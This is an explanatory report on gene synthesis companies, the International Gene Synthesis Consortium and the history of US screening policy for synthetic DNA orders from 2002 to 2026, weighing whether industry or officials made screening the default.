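# Gene synthesis companies and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in US biosecurity policy

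## Synthetic DNA, order screening and the companies' consortium

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends in a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T for the four chemical units (bases) of DNA, and receives the molecule in a tube some days later. Laboratories use such DNA to develop vaccines, detect infections, engineer enzymes and do much routine work. The same service could supply part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. Scientists at Stony Brook in New York showed this in 2002, when they reported building infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from a natural virus.

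Since the early 2000s, some gene synthesis companies have screened orders by checking what customers order and who they are. For most of that time, no US rule required this screening. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common screening standard. The US government made screening part of its biosecurity policy, which aims to prevent the misuse of dangerous organisms and toxins. It first issued advice to the companies and later attached a screening condition to federal research funding.

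### What the companies sell, and to whom

The smallest product is the oligonucleotide, or oligo, a short and usually single-stranded piece of DNA or RNA. Researchers mostly use oligos to copy or detect stretches of longer DNA. Gene-length DNA is double-stranded and ranges from hundreds to many thousands of base pairs (each a base and its partner on the opposite strand). Long pieces with few errors are hard to make, so fewer firms offer them. Other companies sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. US policy documents call synthetic DNA and RNA "synthetic nucleic acids" and the firms that sell them "providers" or, since 2026, "suppliers".

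*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that most purchases are made by pharmaceutical companies, academic institutions, and contract research and manufacturing firms. Buyers in the United States account for about 30 to 40% of the world's purchases, depending on which products are counted, and for a larger share of oligos. That makes the US market hard for any provider to ignore, wherever its factory is. But the percentage includes both private and public buyers, and a rule that works through federal grants directly affects only the public part. Nobody seems to have established how large that part is for gene-length DNA. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, described federal grantees and contractors as "a very large percentage" of US customers.

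Sellers of synthetic DNA are distributed differently around the world from buyers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from IFP, a Washington think tank that wants mandatory screening, counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that provides free screening software, has mapped more than 700 companies in 81 countries, according to a copy of its page on the Longterm Wiki. The IBBIS figure includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines, so the two counts need not conflict. Neither count measures how much DNA each company ships.

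### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university laboratory working on a vaccine orders a 1,500-base-pair gene found in a bacterium on the US list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession and transfer US law regulates. The IGSC's Harmonized Screening Protocol and the first federal guidance set out much the same steps for handling such an order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes both in detail.

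The company first screens the customer. It collects a name, institution, shipping address, country, telephone number and email address, and checks the name against government lists of people and organisations with whom trade is restricted or forbidden. Staff also look for what the federal guidance calls "red flags", which are signs of a problem with the buyer, the destination or the likely use. A known university with a working address normally passes this stage quickly.

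Software then compares the ordered sequence with those of known organisms. IGSC members use the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and at least one large public collection, such as the US National Institutes of Health's GenBank. The software compares the proteins the DNA could encode as well as the DNA itself. A cell reads a gene three bases at a time, and each group of three specifies one building block of a protein. Reading can begin at the first, second or third base on either strand, so a piece of DNA has six possible translations. The federal guidance of 2010 recommended checking all six. Under its "best match" rule, an order counts as a hit and needs a closer look if the known sequence most similar to it belongs to a regulated organism or toxin and no unregulated organism matches equally well.

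For an ordinary order, such as the gene for a fluorescent marker protein, the process ends there and production begins. The vaccine laboratory's gene produces a hit, so a human expert has to examine it. The expert can accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. Some of these reviews are prompted by false alarms. The defence contractor RTX BBN, which supplies screening software, advertises a false positive rate below 2%, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of screening tools. Even at that rate, a company could face up to 20 needless reviews for every thousand harmless sequences.

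Here the expert would ask for the further checks, in which the company verifies the customer independently and asks what the DNA is for. Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?*, a blog post from a research contractor that also works on screening, explains that IGSC members want this answer in writing and compare it with the institution's actual work. A vaccine group that has published on the bacterium should have little trouble, but an individual with no affiliation may need references. Under the consortium's protocol, members supply sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories that can show they do legitimate research.

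If the answers satisfy the company, it makes and ships the gene. Otherwise it can refuse the order, and the 2010 guidance advised companies with unresolved concerns to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Either way, the company keeps its records for eight years, a period the government took from the statute of limitations for unlawful possession of biological agents.

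Much of order screening depends on people, who cost more than the software. IFP considers sequence comparison "the easy part", since free tools exist for it, and says the main expense is checking whether a customer is legitimate.

### The consortium today

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is a trade organisation that has been a not-for-profit California corporation since 2015. In an April 2017 press release, it listed among its aims educating companies and the public about screening and preventing the unauthorised sale of "inappropriate sequences". It also welcomed the Chinese genomics company BGI, South Korea's Bioneer and the Edinburgh Genome Foundry, a university facility. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from EBRC, a US association of engineering biologists, gave the consortium's membership as 23 in April 2022.

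A second large Chinese provider, Tsingke Biotech, belongs to the consortium. Mehta and Hopkins emphasize the Chinese members because China has no national screening rule, yet its biggest providers attest that they follow the consortium's standard. They add that providers based in the United States lead the consortium. James Diggans, an executive at the Californian gene maker Twist Bioscience, has chaired it in recent years.

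The members' share of the market is hard to establish. The usual figure, 80%, comes from the consortium's founding announcement of 19 November 2009, where it refers to worldwide gene synthesis capacity. ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* preserves the text (ATUM is the later name of DNA2.0, one of the five founders). Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), published on a trade site five days after the announcement, adds "according to the companies". Within a day of the announcement, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) had presented the figure as a share of "the synthetic DNA market", and the trade magazine GEN had reported that the founders produced 80% of all synthesized genes.

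These are three different claims. Capacity is what a factory could make, which may be well above what it sells, and the market for synthetic DNA includes oligos, which a figure for gene synthesis leaves out. The 80% is the founders' own estimate for five firms and one product in 2009, so it does not establish the consortium's position in 2026. Twenty-three members would be about one in nine of some 200 gene-length providers, but that fraction does not establish the consortium's position either, because it counts BGI the same as a university facility.

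Consortium members promise to screen sequences and customers, keep records, refuse and report orders where necessary, and comply with the law. A company must demonstrate that it can screen before it joins, but EBRC found that it faces no further test afterward. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a workshop report, describes two sets of sequences that the consortium uses to test new members, a small one of controlled sequences and another of 1,000 that are mostly harmless, and calls both "significantly out of date". Membership is therefore decent evidence that a company once had a working screening system, but much weaker evidence of how it screens orders now.

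The first federal funding condition relied on self-attestation, a signed statement by the provider that it follows the rules, with no outside check. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide, included a sample form, and a provider that stopped complying had 72 hours to notify its federally funded customers and the agencies to which it had attested. Companies often presented their attestation and their IGSC membership together. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening*, from the successor to another of the consortium's founders, lists both and tells customers that the consortium's guidelines fit the executive order behind the federal condition. By then, the private standard was evidently following the federal one at least as much as leading it.

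### The interests inside "industry"

Mehta and Hopkins report broad industry support for putting screening into law, and note that companies seldom welcome requirements. They cite Twist and Ginkgo, a Boston biotechnology company, as examples. Most firms of that size were already screening by 2024. They pay for it while some competitors do not, and a mandate would impose the cost on everyone. The argument appeals to newer firms too. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, a young maker of long DNA, asks Congress for "a level playing field". This doesn't make the security argument insincere, but these companies would have a commercial reason to ask for a mandate even if screening did little for security.

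Screening is a greater burden for oligo makers than for gene vendors, because short sequences resemble many things by chance and so produce more false alarms, and because each sale brings in less money to pay for a review. The government accepted in 2010 that screening would be significantly harder for oligo makers and left them out, but they have since been included. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* warned customers that oligo screening would become stricter from October 2026. Eurofins and Integrated DNA Technologies, a founder of the IGSC, sell both genes and oligos, so the conflict between gene and oligo interests can arise within a single company. The consortium is open to both kinds of business, and Biolytic, a specialist in oligo synthesis technology, has announced that it joined.

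Small providers struggle to spare staff time for customer checks, which require someone to look up publications, affiliations and sanctions lists. IFP thinks this labour has kept some smaller firms from screening at all. Mehta and Hopkins favour a mandate but warn of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to suit the firms they govern, because large incumbents can absorb compliance costs that small firms cannot. Small providers outside the consortium also have no obvious say in what it tells the federal government.

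Manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers may never see an order for a particular sequence, so for them screening is a matter of product design. Under the November 2026 policy, new machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that campaigns for a wider mandate. The policy does not cover machines already in laboratories. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs, 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper. Mail-order gene companies have reason to want strict rules for benchtop machines, since a laboratory with its own synthesizer may order less from them.

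Firms that sell screening bear none of the burden of a mandate and receive part of what other companies spend to comply. Nearly all of these firms are American, and Mehta and Hopkins propose that the government support them with tax incentives and export credit. The Johns Hopkins list marks one of them, RTX BBN, as an IGSC member, so the consortium represents companies that must screen but also includes one that profits from the requirement.

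### US policy from 2010 to 2026

The main federal steps are few:

- October 2010: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued voluntary guidance for providers of double-stranded DNA.
- 2023: HHS revised the guidance, still voluntary, and extended its advice to customers, resellers and benchtop manufacturers, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the department's preparedness office, sets out. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a funding condition.
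- 29 April 2024: the White House science office published the condition in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Recipients of federal research funds were to buy only from providers that follow it.
- 5 May 2025: President Trump, who had withdrawn the AI order, signed another on biological research. It told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 Framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.
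- 5 November 2026: the White House issued the replacement, which takes full effect in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, is to verify screening systems and test suppliers.

Under all of these steps, privately funded buyers can still use a provider that does not screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole US market, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of that kind.

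The companies were screening orders before the government advised it. The IGSC announced its protocol eight days before HHS released its first draft guidance in November 2009, and some of its best-known members now want a screening law. But a federal advisory board had recommended common screening standards in 2006, three years before the consortium existed, and the first funding condition resulted from an executive order on AI. It is therefore unclear whether the companies' influence made screening the default or whether they mainly built and supported something that others would have chosen anyway.

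## The case that the companies wrote the rules first

The consortium's protocol came eight days before the government's draft guidance, but the case for the companies also rests on earlier events. At least one company began checking sequences soon after the attacks of 2001, and in 2005 its founder asked federal advisers to make such checks legally required. In 2009, before any US agency had published a screening standard, the industry publicly debated how strict screening should be. On this reading, officials mostly endorsed a system that was already in use.

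### Blue Heron and the first consortium

Blue Heron Biotechnology, a gene maker in Bothell, Washington, at first screened only its customers. *Double-Edged DNA*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology written while the federal guidance was still a draft, reports that the company added sequence screening after 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Blue Heron became the test site for Blackwatch, a program from the Seattle firm Craic Computing that compared each order with a database of pathogen DNA. Epstein and colleagues explain that Blackwatch used its own database of select agent genomes, so Blue Heron did not have to send a customer's confidential sequence to an outside one. If an order matched closely, an expert on the staff examined the sequence and the customer.

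Blue Heron found many pathogen sequences this way but no malicious customer. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever and had been discovered in Zambia the year before. The laboratory wanted two genes for the virus's coat, presumably to develop a vaccine. Blue Heron reviewed the order and filled it.

John Mulligan, the company's founder, described this work on 1 July 2005 to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new federal advisory body. His slides, which NSABB (2005) posted, give three recent orders that had set off the software:

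- One sequence was identical to about 30% of a toxin protein. That fragment does nothing by itself, and vaccine developers often work with it.
- Another was 85% identical to a pathogen's gene but 95% identical to a sequence from a harmless organism.
- The third resembled part of a virus, but it was a control sequence that laboratories commonly use to switch genes on.

Each case needed a biologist with a PhD to decide whether Blue Heron should supply the gene.

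Mulligan then asked for regulation. He pointed out that US law made it illegal to supply certain sequences but did not require companies to look for them. He wanted a "positive requirement" to check orders against an official list of "select sequences", each defined by a reference sequence and a percentage of similarity to it. The most dangerous sequences would require a permit. Companies would report orders for related sequences to a central database, because a buyer could otherwise get the parts of a virus from several companies and break no rule until the parts were assembled. Most orders would not need to be reported.

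Mulligan's slides are the best single piece of evidence for the companies. Mulligan asked for a duty to screen seventeen months before the same board recommended one, and the federal government has still not imposed one on the whole market. The slides also show that Blue Heron could have lost customers under the wrong kind of rule. Mulligan warned that if companies had to disclose every order, pharmaceutical researchers would stop outsourcing their gene synthesis and buy their own machines, which would make the technology harder to control. Blue Heron would have kept those customers under a rule that relied on a short official list.

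Companies already disliked a law Congress passed in December 2004, which made unauthorised synthesis of variola, the smallpox virus, a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison. The law covered any virus with more than 85% of variola's gene sequence, which arguably included vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Companies worried that an ordinary order could implicate them in a felony. They also got bad publicity in June 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to have 78 base pairs of variola DNA delivered to a house in London.

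That summer Blue Heron formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis (ICPS) with GeneArt, Codon Devices, Coda Genomics, BaseClear, Bioneer and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders wanted to reduce the chance of misuse and to lobby for sensible, well-defined regulation, which they hoped would be in place before anything bad happened. The smallpox law was their example of what to avoid. The government published its first draft of federal rules three years after the consortium formed.

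ICPS members also worked with the FBI on a pilot project, the Synthetic Biology Tripwire Initiative, and by October 2007 they had an agreed way to report suspicious orders. The 2010 federal guidance also directed companies with unresolved concerns to the FBI. The ICPS depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive, but many of the same people and firms carried on, and Blue Heron, GeneArt and IDT helped found the IGSC. As late as September 2010, TV Worldwide's *Meeting Two* (2010), a programme for a federal bioethics hearing, listed IDT's lawyer Damon Terrill as both president of the ICPS and a representative of the IGSC.

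### The contest over standards

In April 2007 five firms in Germany set up a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). A year later they held a workshop in Munich with experts from Europe and the United States. The members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and to share the work of building a screening system. By mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code of conduct. Under the draft, software would compare each order with GenBank, and a human expert would determine the closest match. If that match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before making the DNA.

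Many providers already worked roughly this way, but it was expensive. The price of synthetic DNA was falling quickly, so each order brought in less money to pay for an expert's time.

In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed screening orders with software alone, with no expert review. The software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would update frequently. This would be faster and cheaper, but it could catch only sequences already on the list, whereas an expert with access to all of GenBank might recognise an unlisted relative of a pathogen. Critics objected that the plan was weaker than the methods many firms were already using. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". By September, GeneArt and DNA2.0 had dropped the proposal.

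No law or federal standard required the companies to write these rules. The two biggest firms in the market tried to move the industry toward a cheaper rule and failed within a few months, though no regulator stopped them. Their failure counts against the common suspicion that firms that regulate themselves will settle on the cheapest rule they can defend.

The IASB finished its code at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 November 2009, and left the technical details to an expert group it would set up later. All five members endorsed the code, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon adopted it too. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write the code, said in Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that if enough firms joined, "the war will be over". But Blue Heron and GeneArt declined to sign. According to Issues in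 Science and Technology, they objected to leaving key technical decisions to experts who did not answer directly to the companies.

By then, GeneArt and DNA2.0 had been meeting secretly with other large providers. On 19 November they joined Blue Heron, IDT and GenScript in announcing the IGSC and its Harmonized Screening Protocol. The new protocol kept human review and did not revive the cheap option. Issues in Science and Technology described the two standards as "remarkably similar" and differing mainly in how they were developed. Any firm could help draft the IASB code, while a self-selected group of the largest suppliers wrote the IGSC protocol in private. IDT said in Lab Bulletin that it helped lead the work.

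If the two standards required nearly the same screening, the last stage of the contest was probably about control. The IASB had planned to certify firms every year, hear complaints about them and perhaps send them fake orders for pathogen sequences to see whether they noticed. Companies that passed could display a seal of approval. The IGSC does not retest firms once they have joined. In an announcement preserved by ATUM, its founders urged every gene synthesis company to adopt their approach but invited only those with "significant business" to join. Smaller firms in the United States and Europe worried that nobody would consider their interests. The claim that "the companies" wrote the rules is therefore too broad, since five large companies wrote the version that lasted.

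### What the protocol requires, and how it changed

The protocol has five parts. The first, sequence screening, applies to the complete sequence of every gene order. When the founders announced the protocol, they were still compiling their common database of regulated pathogens, and each firm used its own in the meantime.

The second part, customer screening, requires members to establish who the customer is and whether they may receive the DNA, "in accordance with national guidelines", with special attention to genes from select agents. That wording left much for governments to decide. The US draft published the following week covered warning signs in a customer's behaviour more fully.

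The third part is the rule that records be kept for eight years, which also appears in the 2010 federal guidance. The match does not show that either side copied the other, because both could have taken the figure from the same statute of limitations.

The fourth part covers refusal and reporting, and accounts differ on whether companies have to do either. In the founding announcement, companies "reserve the right" to refuse any order and to notify the authorities, so they could choose not to without breaking their word. According to Issues in Science and Technology, members must reject any order that encodes an infectious virus or working toxin on the select agent list, and must refuse and report an order if further checks on the customer give grounds for suspicion. Terrill (2010), testifying for the consortium before the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, again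 spoke of a right, and added that no member had yet needed to use the FBI's reporting channel.

The last part, regulatory compliance, commits members to obeying the laws on making, possessing, transporting and exporting their products, which they already had to do.

The consortium published version 2 on 19 November 2017, eight years after the first announcement. The common database was in use by then, and the new version required annual updates to it. Version 2 went beyond the 2010 federal guidance by covering more than select agents and allowing screening methods other than the government's "best match" rule. It also required human review of ambiguous results and reserved regulated pathogen sequences for *bona fide* institutions.

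Epstein and colleagues note that the term *bona fide* later entered the revised federal guidance of 2023, as a condition for buying sequences of concern. This is a rare case in which a reader can trace particular words from the companies' text to the government's. But the term was already in federal law, which made an exception for "bona fide research" in its ban on unjustified possession of biological agents. The 2010 guidance had drawn on that law for its rule on records.

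Version 2.1, of May 2020, is better evidence that the consortium sometimes acted first. It recommended screening oligo pools, which are mixtures of many different short sequences, at a time when federal guidance covered only double-stranded DNA. Three months later, HHS asked for comments on extending the guidance, and it made the change in 2023.

The consortium nevertheless presented its revisions as ways to keep up with official standards. Version 2 says it is meant to help ensure "broad compliance" with the HHS guidance, and in a release carried by SynBioBeta the consortium promised further revisions as international standards changed. Version 3 followed in 2024, after the executive order on AI. Blue Heron was proposing rules to the government in 2005. Two decades later its successor, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, was assuring customers that the private rules fitted the federal ones.

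### Why competitors would police one another

Firms that compete on price have a reason to screen as little as possible, so the account has to explain why they did more. Maurer, who had helped to write the IASB code, later offered a general explanation. *The New Self-Governance* compares artificial DNA with other industries that have created private standards, including coffee, dolphin-safe tuna, fisheries, lumber and food processing. Nearly all of these schemes get their force from large companies that can impose conditions on their suppliers. These companies are constrained too, because they compete with a few rivals for the same consumers, whom Maurer calls a "shadow electorate". Maurer also argues that firms often gain by handing real power to suppliers and outside organisations. *Self-Governance in Science* adds that private rules are especially useful where research crosses so many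 borders that ordinary regulation and treaties are impractical.

Parts of this fit gene synthesis well. Drug companies buy in volume and would not want to be linked to a supplier that had equipped a terrorist. The IASB designed its seal of approval to give careful firms an advantage with customers, and planned annual certification because it expected large customers to want more than a logo. A scandal at one supplier would also have hurt the others, so each had a reason to care how its rivals screened. Ralf Wagner, GeneArt's chief executive, said at the IGSC's founding that the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record". This helps explain why a cheaper screening standard could lose.

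But Maurer had taken a side in the contest he was describing, and the winners did not behave quite as his theory suggests. Blue Heron and GeneArt refused the IASB code because it gave power to outsiders, which firms should find worthwhile under his theory. Pressure from customers is also hard to find in the record. Issues in Science and Technology mentions a boycott of companies that do not screen only as something buyers could do, and quotes an editorial in *Nature* that called relying on such pressure "just a hope". Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* reports that even the code's chief architect, Markus Fischer of the German firm Entelechon, expected legislation to complement it once the field matured.

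Some also feared that competition would lower screening standards. At a workshop in Washington in January 2010, one participant warned that if the government endorsed its "best match" method, the companies that favoured fast and cheap screening would adopt it and the rest would have to follow. The government did endorse it, but version 2 of the IGSC's written standard went beyond it, which supports Maurer's view. However, nobody outside the companies was checking whether every member screened as well as the standard required. The federal guidance was non-binding, and *Screening State of Play* describes providers as governing themselves through the consortium.

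### Testing the account against the dates

Later writers disagree about whether the companies or the government came first. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) credits the IGSC with introducing screening efforts in 2009 and puts HHS second. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* treats the government's guidance as an independent and weaker text that followed two industry protocols. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* starts with the advisory board's 2006 report, which it says both the companies and HHS followed. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* describes the protocol as practical details for carrying out the 2010 guidance, and *Safety by design* dates the protocol to 2010.

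The consortium has encouraged the last of these versions. Epstein and colleagues quote it as saying that it responded to the 2010 guidance "by publishing the first version of its Harmonized Screening Protocol". This cannot be true of the protocol announced in 2009. Terrill showed the bioethics commission that protocol's cover page on 14 September 2010, four weeks before HHS issued the final guidance. The consortium may have meant a later edition, or it may have found it useful to present its standard as a response to the government's. Either way, it was probably not trying to take credit for leading.

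Terrill's testimony is more damaging to the claim that the companies led. Terrill said that the members' joint work with the agencies drafting the federal guidance "contributed significantly to bringing the member companies together", and that they decided to combine their screening efforts while attending an FBI conference in San Francisco in the autumn of 2009. As a company lawyer addressing a federal commission, Terrill had some reason to be gracious about the government's part. But this is a founder's account from within a year of the events, and by that account the consortium was partly a product of federal policymaking.

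Given that history, the eight-day gap proves very little. An interagency group had been working on guidelines since June 2007, ten months before the IASB's first workshop, and an agency does not write and clear a *Federal Register* notice in a week, so the draft of 27 November cannot have been a reply to the protocol of 19 November. The companies also did not have to wait for publication to learn what officials were thinking. The founding announcement mentions more than three years of close consultation with the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State, and US officials attended the IASB's November workshop. A simpler explanation for the protocol's date is that the IASB had released its rival code sixteen days earlier and was seeking signatories.

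The early screening was also less voluntary than it sounds. In slides, Mulligan presented Blue Heron's checks as a way to comply with the select agent regulations, which make it illegal to supply certain DNA to anyone without government approval. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a law article, argues that the regulations "effectively" require screening for the sequences they cover, because a provider can hardly obey them without looking at what it sells. The government took a similar view in its draft, published in the Federal Register (2009), where it explained that many of its recommendations reminded companies of existing obligations. George Church, a biologist at Harvard, had the wider idea of screening every order before Mulligan did. The proposal he circulated in 2004 included a clearinghouse that would look for related orders placed with different vendors.

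The companies' claim that they wrote the rules first is partly right. The select agent rules did not specify how to screen orders or what to do about a sequence that only resembled a dangerous one, and firms such as Blue Heron worked that out themselves. By the mid-2000s, many suppliers in the United States and Europe were screening orders, but the US government had not yet published a method. HHS acknowledged in 2010 that it had developed its guidance in the context of existing industry protocols. The industry had also rejected fully automated screening before the draft federal guidance appeared.

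It is harder to show that the companies determined what the government then wrote. On 11 January 2010 the IGSC called the draft guidance largely consistent with its protocol and said it would test and implement the details that differed. Terrill later promised that members would adopt the final guidance in full, even where that meant changing their practices. They would have had less to change if they had dictated the federal text.

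The government's version was also not clearly a diluted copy of the companies' protocol. Issues in Science and Technology reports the criticism that the government's "best match" method would miss dangerous organisms that were not select agents, such as the SARS virus. But Epstein and colleagues point out that the IGSC's protocol called for follow-up only on sequences from agents regulated in the United States or the European Union, while the federal draft left companies free to look more widely. The two groups talked often but drafted separately, which may explain why their texts had different gaps.

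In testimony in 2010, Terrill suggested that governments might make verified screening a condition of using public research money to buy synthetic genes. That request seems to anticipate the funding condition the White House introduced in 2024, though the White House relied on the companies' own attestations. The advisory board had already recommended tying federal funds to compliant vendors in December 2006, almost four years before Terrill's testimony.

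## The case that security specialists and officials chose screening

When Terrill suggested in 2010 that governments make research funding conditional on screening, the idea was already familiar in Washington. In a second account, screening became the default because of security specialists and the officials they advised. The companies supplied working methods, but a Harvard biologist proposed that vendors check every order, a federal board endorsed common standards, and a small community of analysts repeated the same proposals until a White House adopted one.

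### From poliovirus to a federal board

In 2002, the Stony Brook team synthesized poliovirus from published sequence data and short pieces of commercially available DNA. Virologists learned little from this, because researchers had known since 1981 that a DNA copy of the virus's genome could give rise to live virus. But the earlier copy had come from a real virus, and Epstein and colleagues think this difference shifted the policy debate. Eckard Wimmer, one of the team, told the *New York Times* that the study was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". US controls dealt mainly with who could possess and transfer dangerous organisms. If an attacker could order DNA instead, the companies that sold it were an obvious place to intervene.

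In June 2004 synthetic biologists held an early conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and shortly afterwards George Church circulated a plan for preventing misuse of their field. Vendors would compare all orders with the sequences of select agents. A clearinghouse would investigate matches and alert the vendor and the police if something seemed wrong. Researchers approved in advance would be exempt. Church also wanted licences for synthesis machines and chemicals, and explained how to test and fund the system.

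Blue Heron was already screening by then. Church added the idea of a screening system that would cover everyone. Twenty years later, officials and companies were still arguing about several parts of that system, including tests of screening, the cost of screening, and synthesis machines in customers' own laboratories.

The federal advisory board on biosecurity, the NSABB, also set up in 2004, officially considered such ideas. Its members are experts in biology, law and security, and officials from agencies that fund life science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. David Relman, who chaired its working group on synthetic DNA, presented the group's advice in *NSABB Working Group on Synthetic Genomics Recommendations to the Board* (2006). The group had eight voting members, including a judge and a retired Air Force general, and 14 federal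 representatives, including one from the intelligence agencies. John Mulligan of Blue Heron, who had briefed the board the year before, was not a member, but Relman listed "industry experts" first among the people the group had consulted.

Relman's group wanted the government to work out which sequences companies should look for and to develop standards for screening orders, interpreting the results and keeping records. It also wanted federal grantees and contractors to order only from providers that screened. The full board approved a report in December 2006, but accounts differ on whether its requirements extended beyond grantees and contractors. Relman's slides list no buying or screening requirement for anyone else. Issues in Science and Technology quotes the final report as recommending that the government "require that orders be screened by providers" and interprets this as a call for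 binding regulation. Epstein and colleagues also list mandatory common standards as a recommendation separate from the funding condition. By any of these accounts, the board recommended the substance of the 2024 Framework more than 17 years before the White House issued it.

HHS traced its 2010 guidance to this board. It said that agencies had deliberated over the board's recommendations, and that one of the policy actions that followed was to support "a screening infrastructure" for providers and users of synthetic DNA. HHS mentioned the industry's protocols only as context. This is good evidence that the government's work on screening began with its own advisers, but it is not conclusive, because an agency issuing new guidance has good reason to cite an official board rather than a trade group.

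### Officials turn down a mandate

The White House convened an interagency working group in June 2007 to respond to the board. The group chose voluntary guidelines over a legal requirement, and the government would try them out for a few years.

The government's reasons for choosing voluntary guidance were partly practical. The technology and the market were changing quickly, and agencies could update guidelines to keep up, while formal rules are slow to write and hard to amend. Voluntary guidance did not require the government to set up an enforcement system. Officials also worried that binding rules would delay legitimate research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

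In 2007 officials declined to impose a legal duty to screen, partly for the sake of US companies, even though Mulligan's company and the government's own expert board both wanted one. Other companies may have felt differently.

The specialists and officials therefore made different decisions. The specialists largely settled what the government should ask companies to do, and the officials decided to make compliance voluntary. The officials' decision mattered at least as much, because it left the companies in charge of their own screening for fourteen years after the guidance appeared.

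### Seventeen options

While the interagency group was at work, a private study, *Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007), examined the alternatives more fully than any official body had. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded the 20-month study. Its four writers came from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They set out 17 policy options aimed at DNA companies, owners of synthesis machines, and laboratories, and rated each on how well it would prevent attacks and accidents or help with the response, how much it would cost and whether it would impede research.

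The authors recommended nothing. They did, however, assemble three sample packages, beginning with the measures that they thought offered the most benefit for the least burden:

- The first package required gene companies to screen orders with approved software.
- The second added a check by a biosafety professional that each buyer was legitimate, and licences for owners of DNA synthesizers.
- The third extended screening to oligo makers and required a licence to buy the chemicals for synthesis.

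Gene companies came first because there were only about 50 of them in the world, and because a customer who orders whole genes is in effect hiring the company's skilled staff to do the difficult work. The matter seemed urgent because experts at the study's workshops thought that building most viruses might become easier within ten years than getting them from nature or a laboratory, though it would remain harder for the next five.

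The J. Craig Venter Institute's *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* later claimed that HHS's 2010 guidance was "a modified version of one of those options." The modification was considerable, because the option began with the word "require" and involved approved software, but HHS did not require anything or approve any software.

The government could have started by licensing machines or by having biosafety officers vouch for buyers, and either would have put new duties on laboratories. Instead it chose screening, the option closest to what many gene companies were already doing. Specialists had proposed the options, but the companies' existing practice probably made screening look much easier than the others.

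Few people outside this circle had a say. The study left out broader social questions about biotechnology by design. On the day it was published, the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation critical of new technologies, and other civil society groups replied with "Syns of Omission". Mongabay's *Civil society organizations respond to report on synthetic biology governance* (2007) reports that these groups had repeatedly asked for a wide public debate on how to oversee the field. Two years later, the government instead took comments on a draft about how to screen.

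### The same proposal, eight years later

In October 2015 two analysts at the Venter Institute, Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman, reviewed the first five years of the HHS guidance. Friedman had co-written the 2007 study, and Sloan funded both. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute's summary (2015), they found that most of the industry was complying voluntarily, but that falling DNA prices and foreign competitors that might not screen would make this harder to sustain. They said the government could strengthen the guidance by requiring federal grantees and contractors to buy only from compliant companies, or by giving the companies a curated database of sequences of concern.

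The first of these was the board's 2006 recommendation. Federal officials met with the institute about the report, but made no concerted effort to review the guidance until 2018. That January, Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. The White House science office began a review the same year and HHS held several meetings, but the effort lapsed. HHS resumed in August 2020 by asking for public comments.

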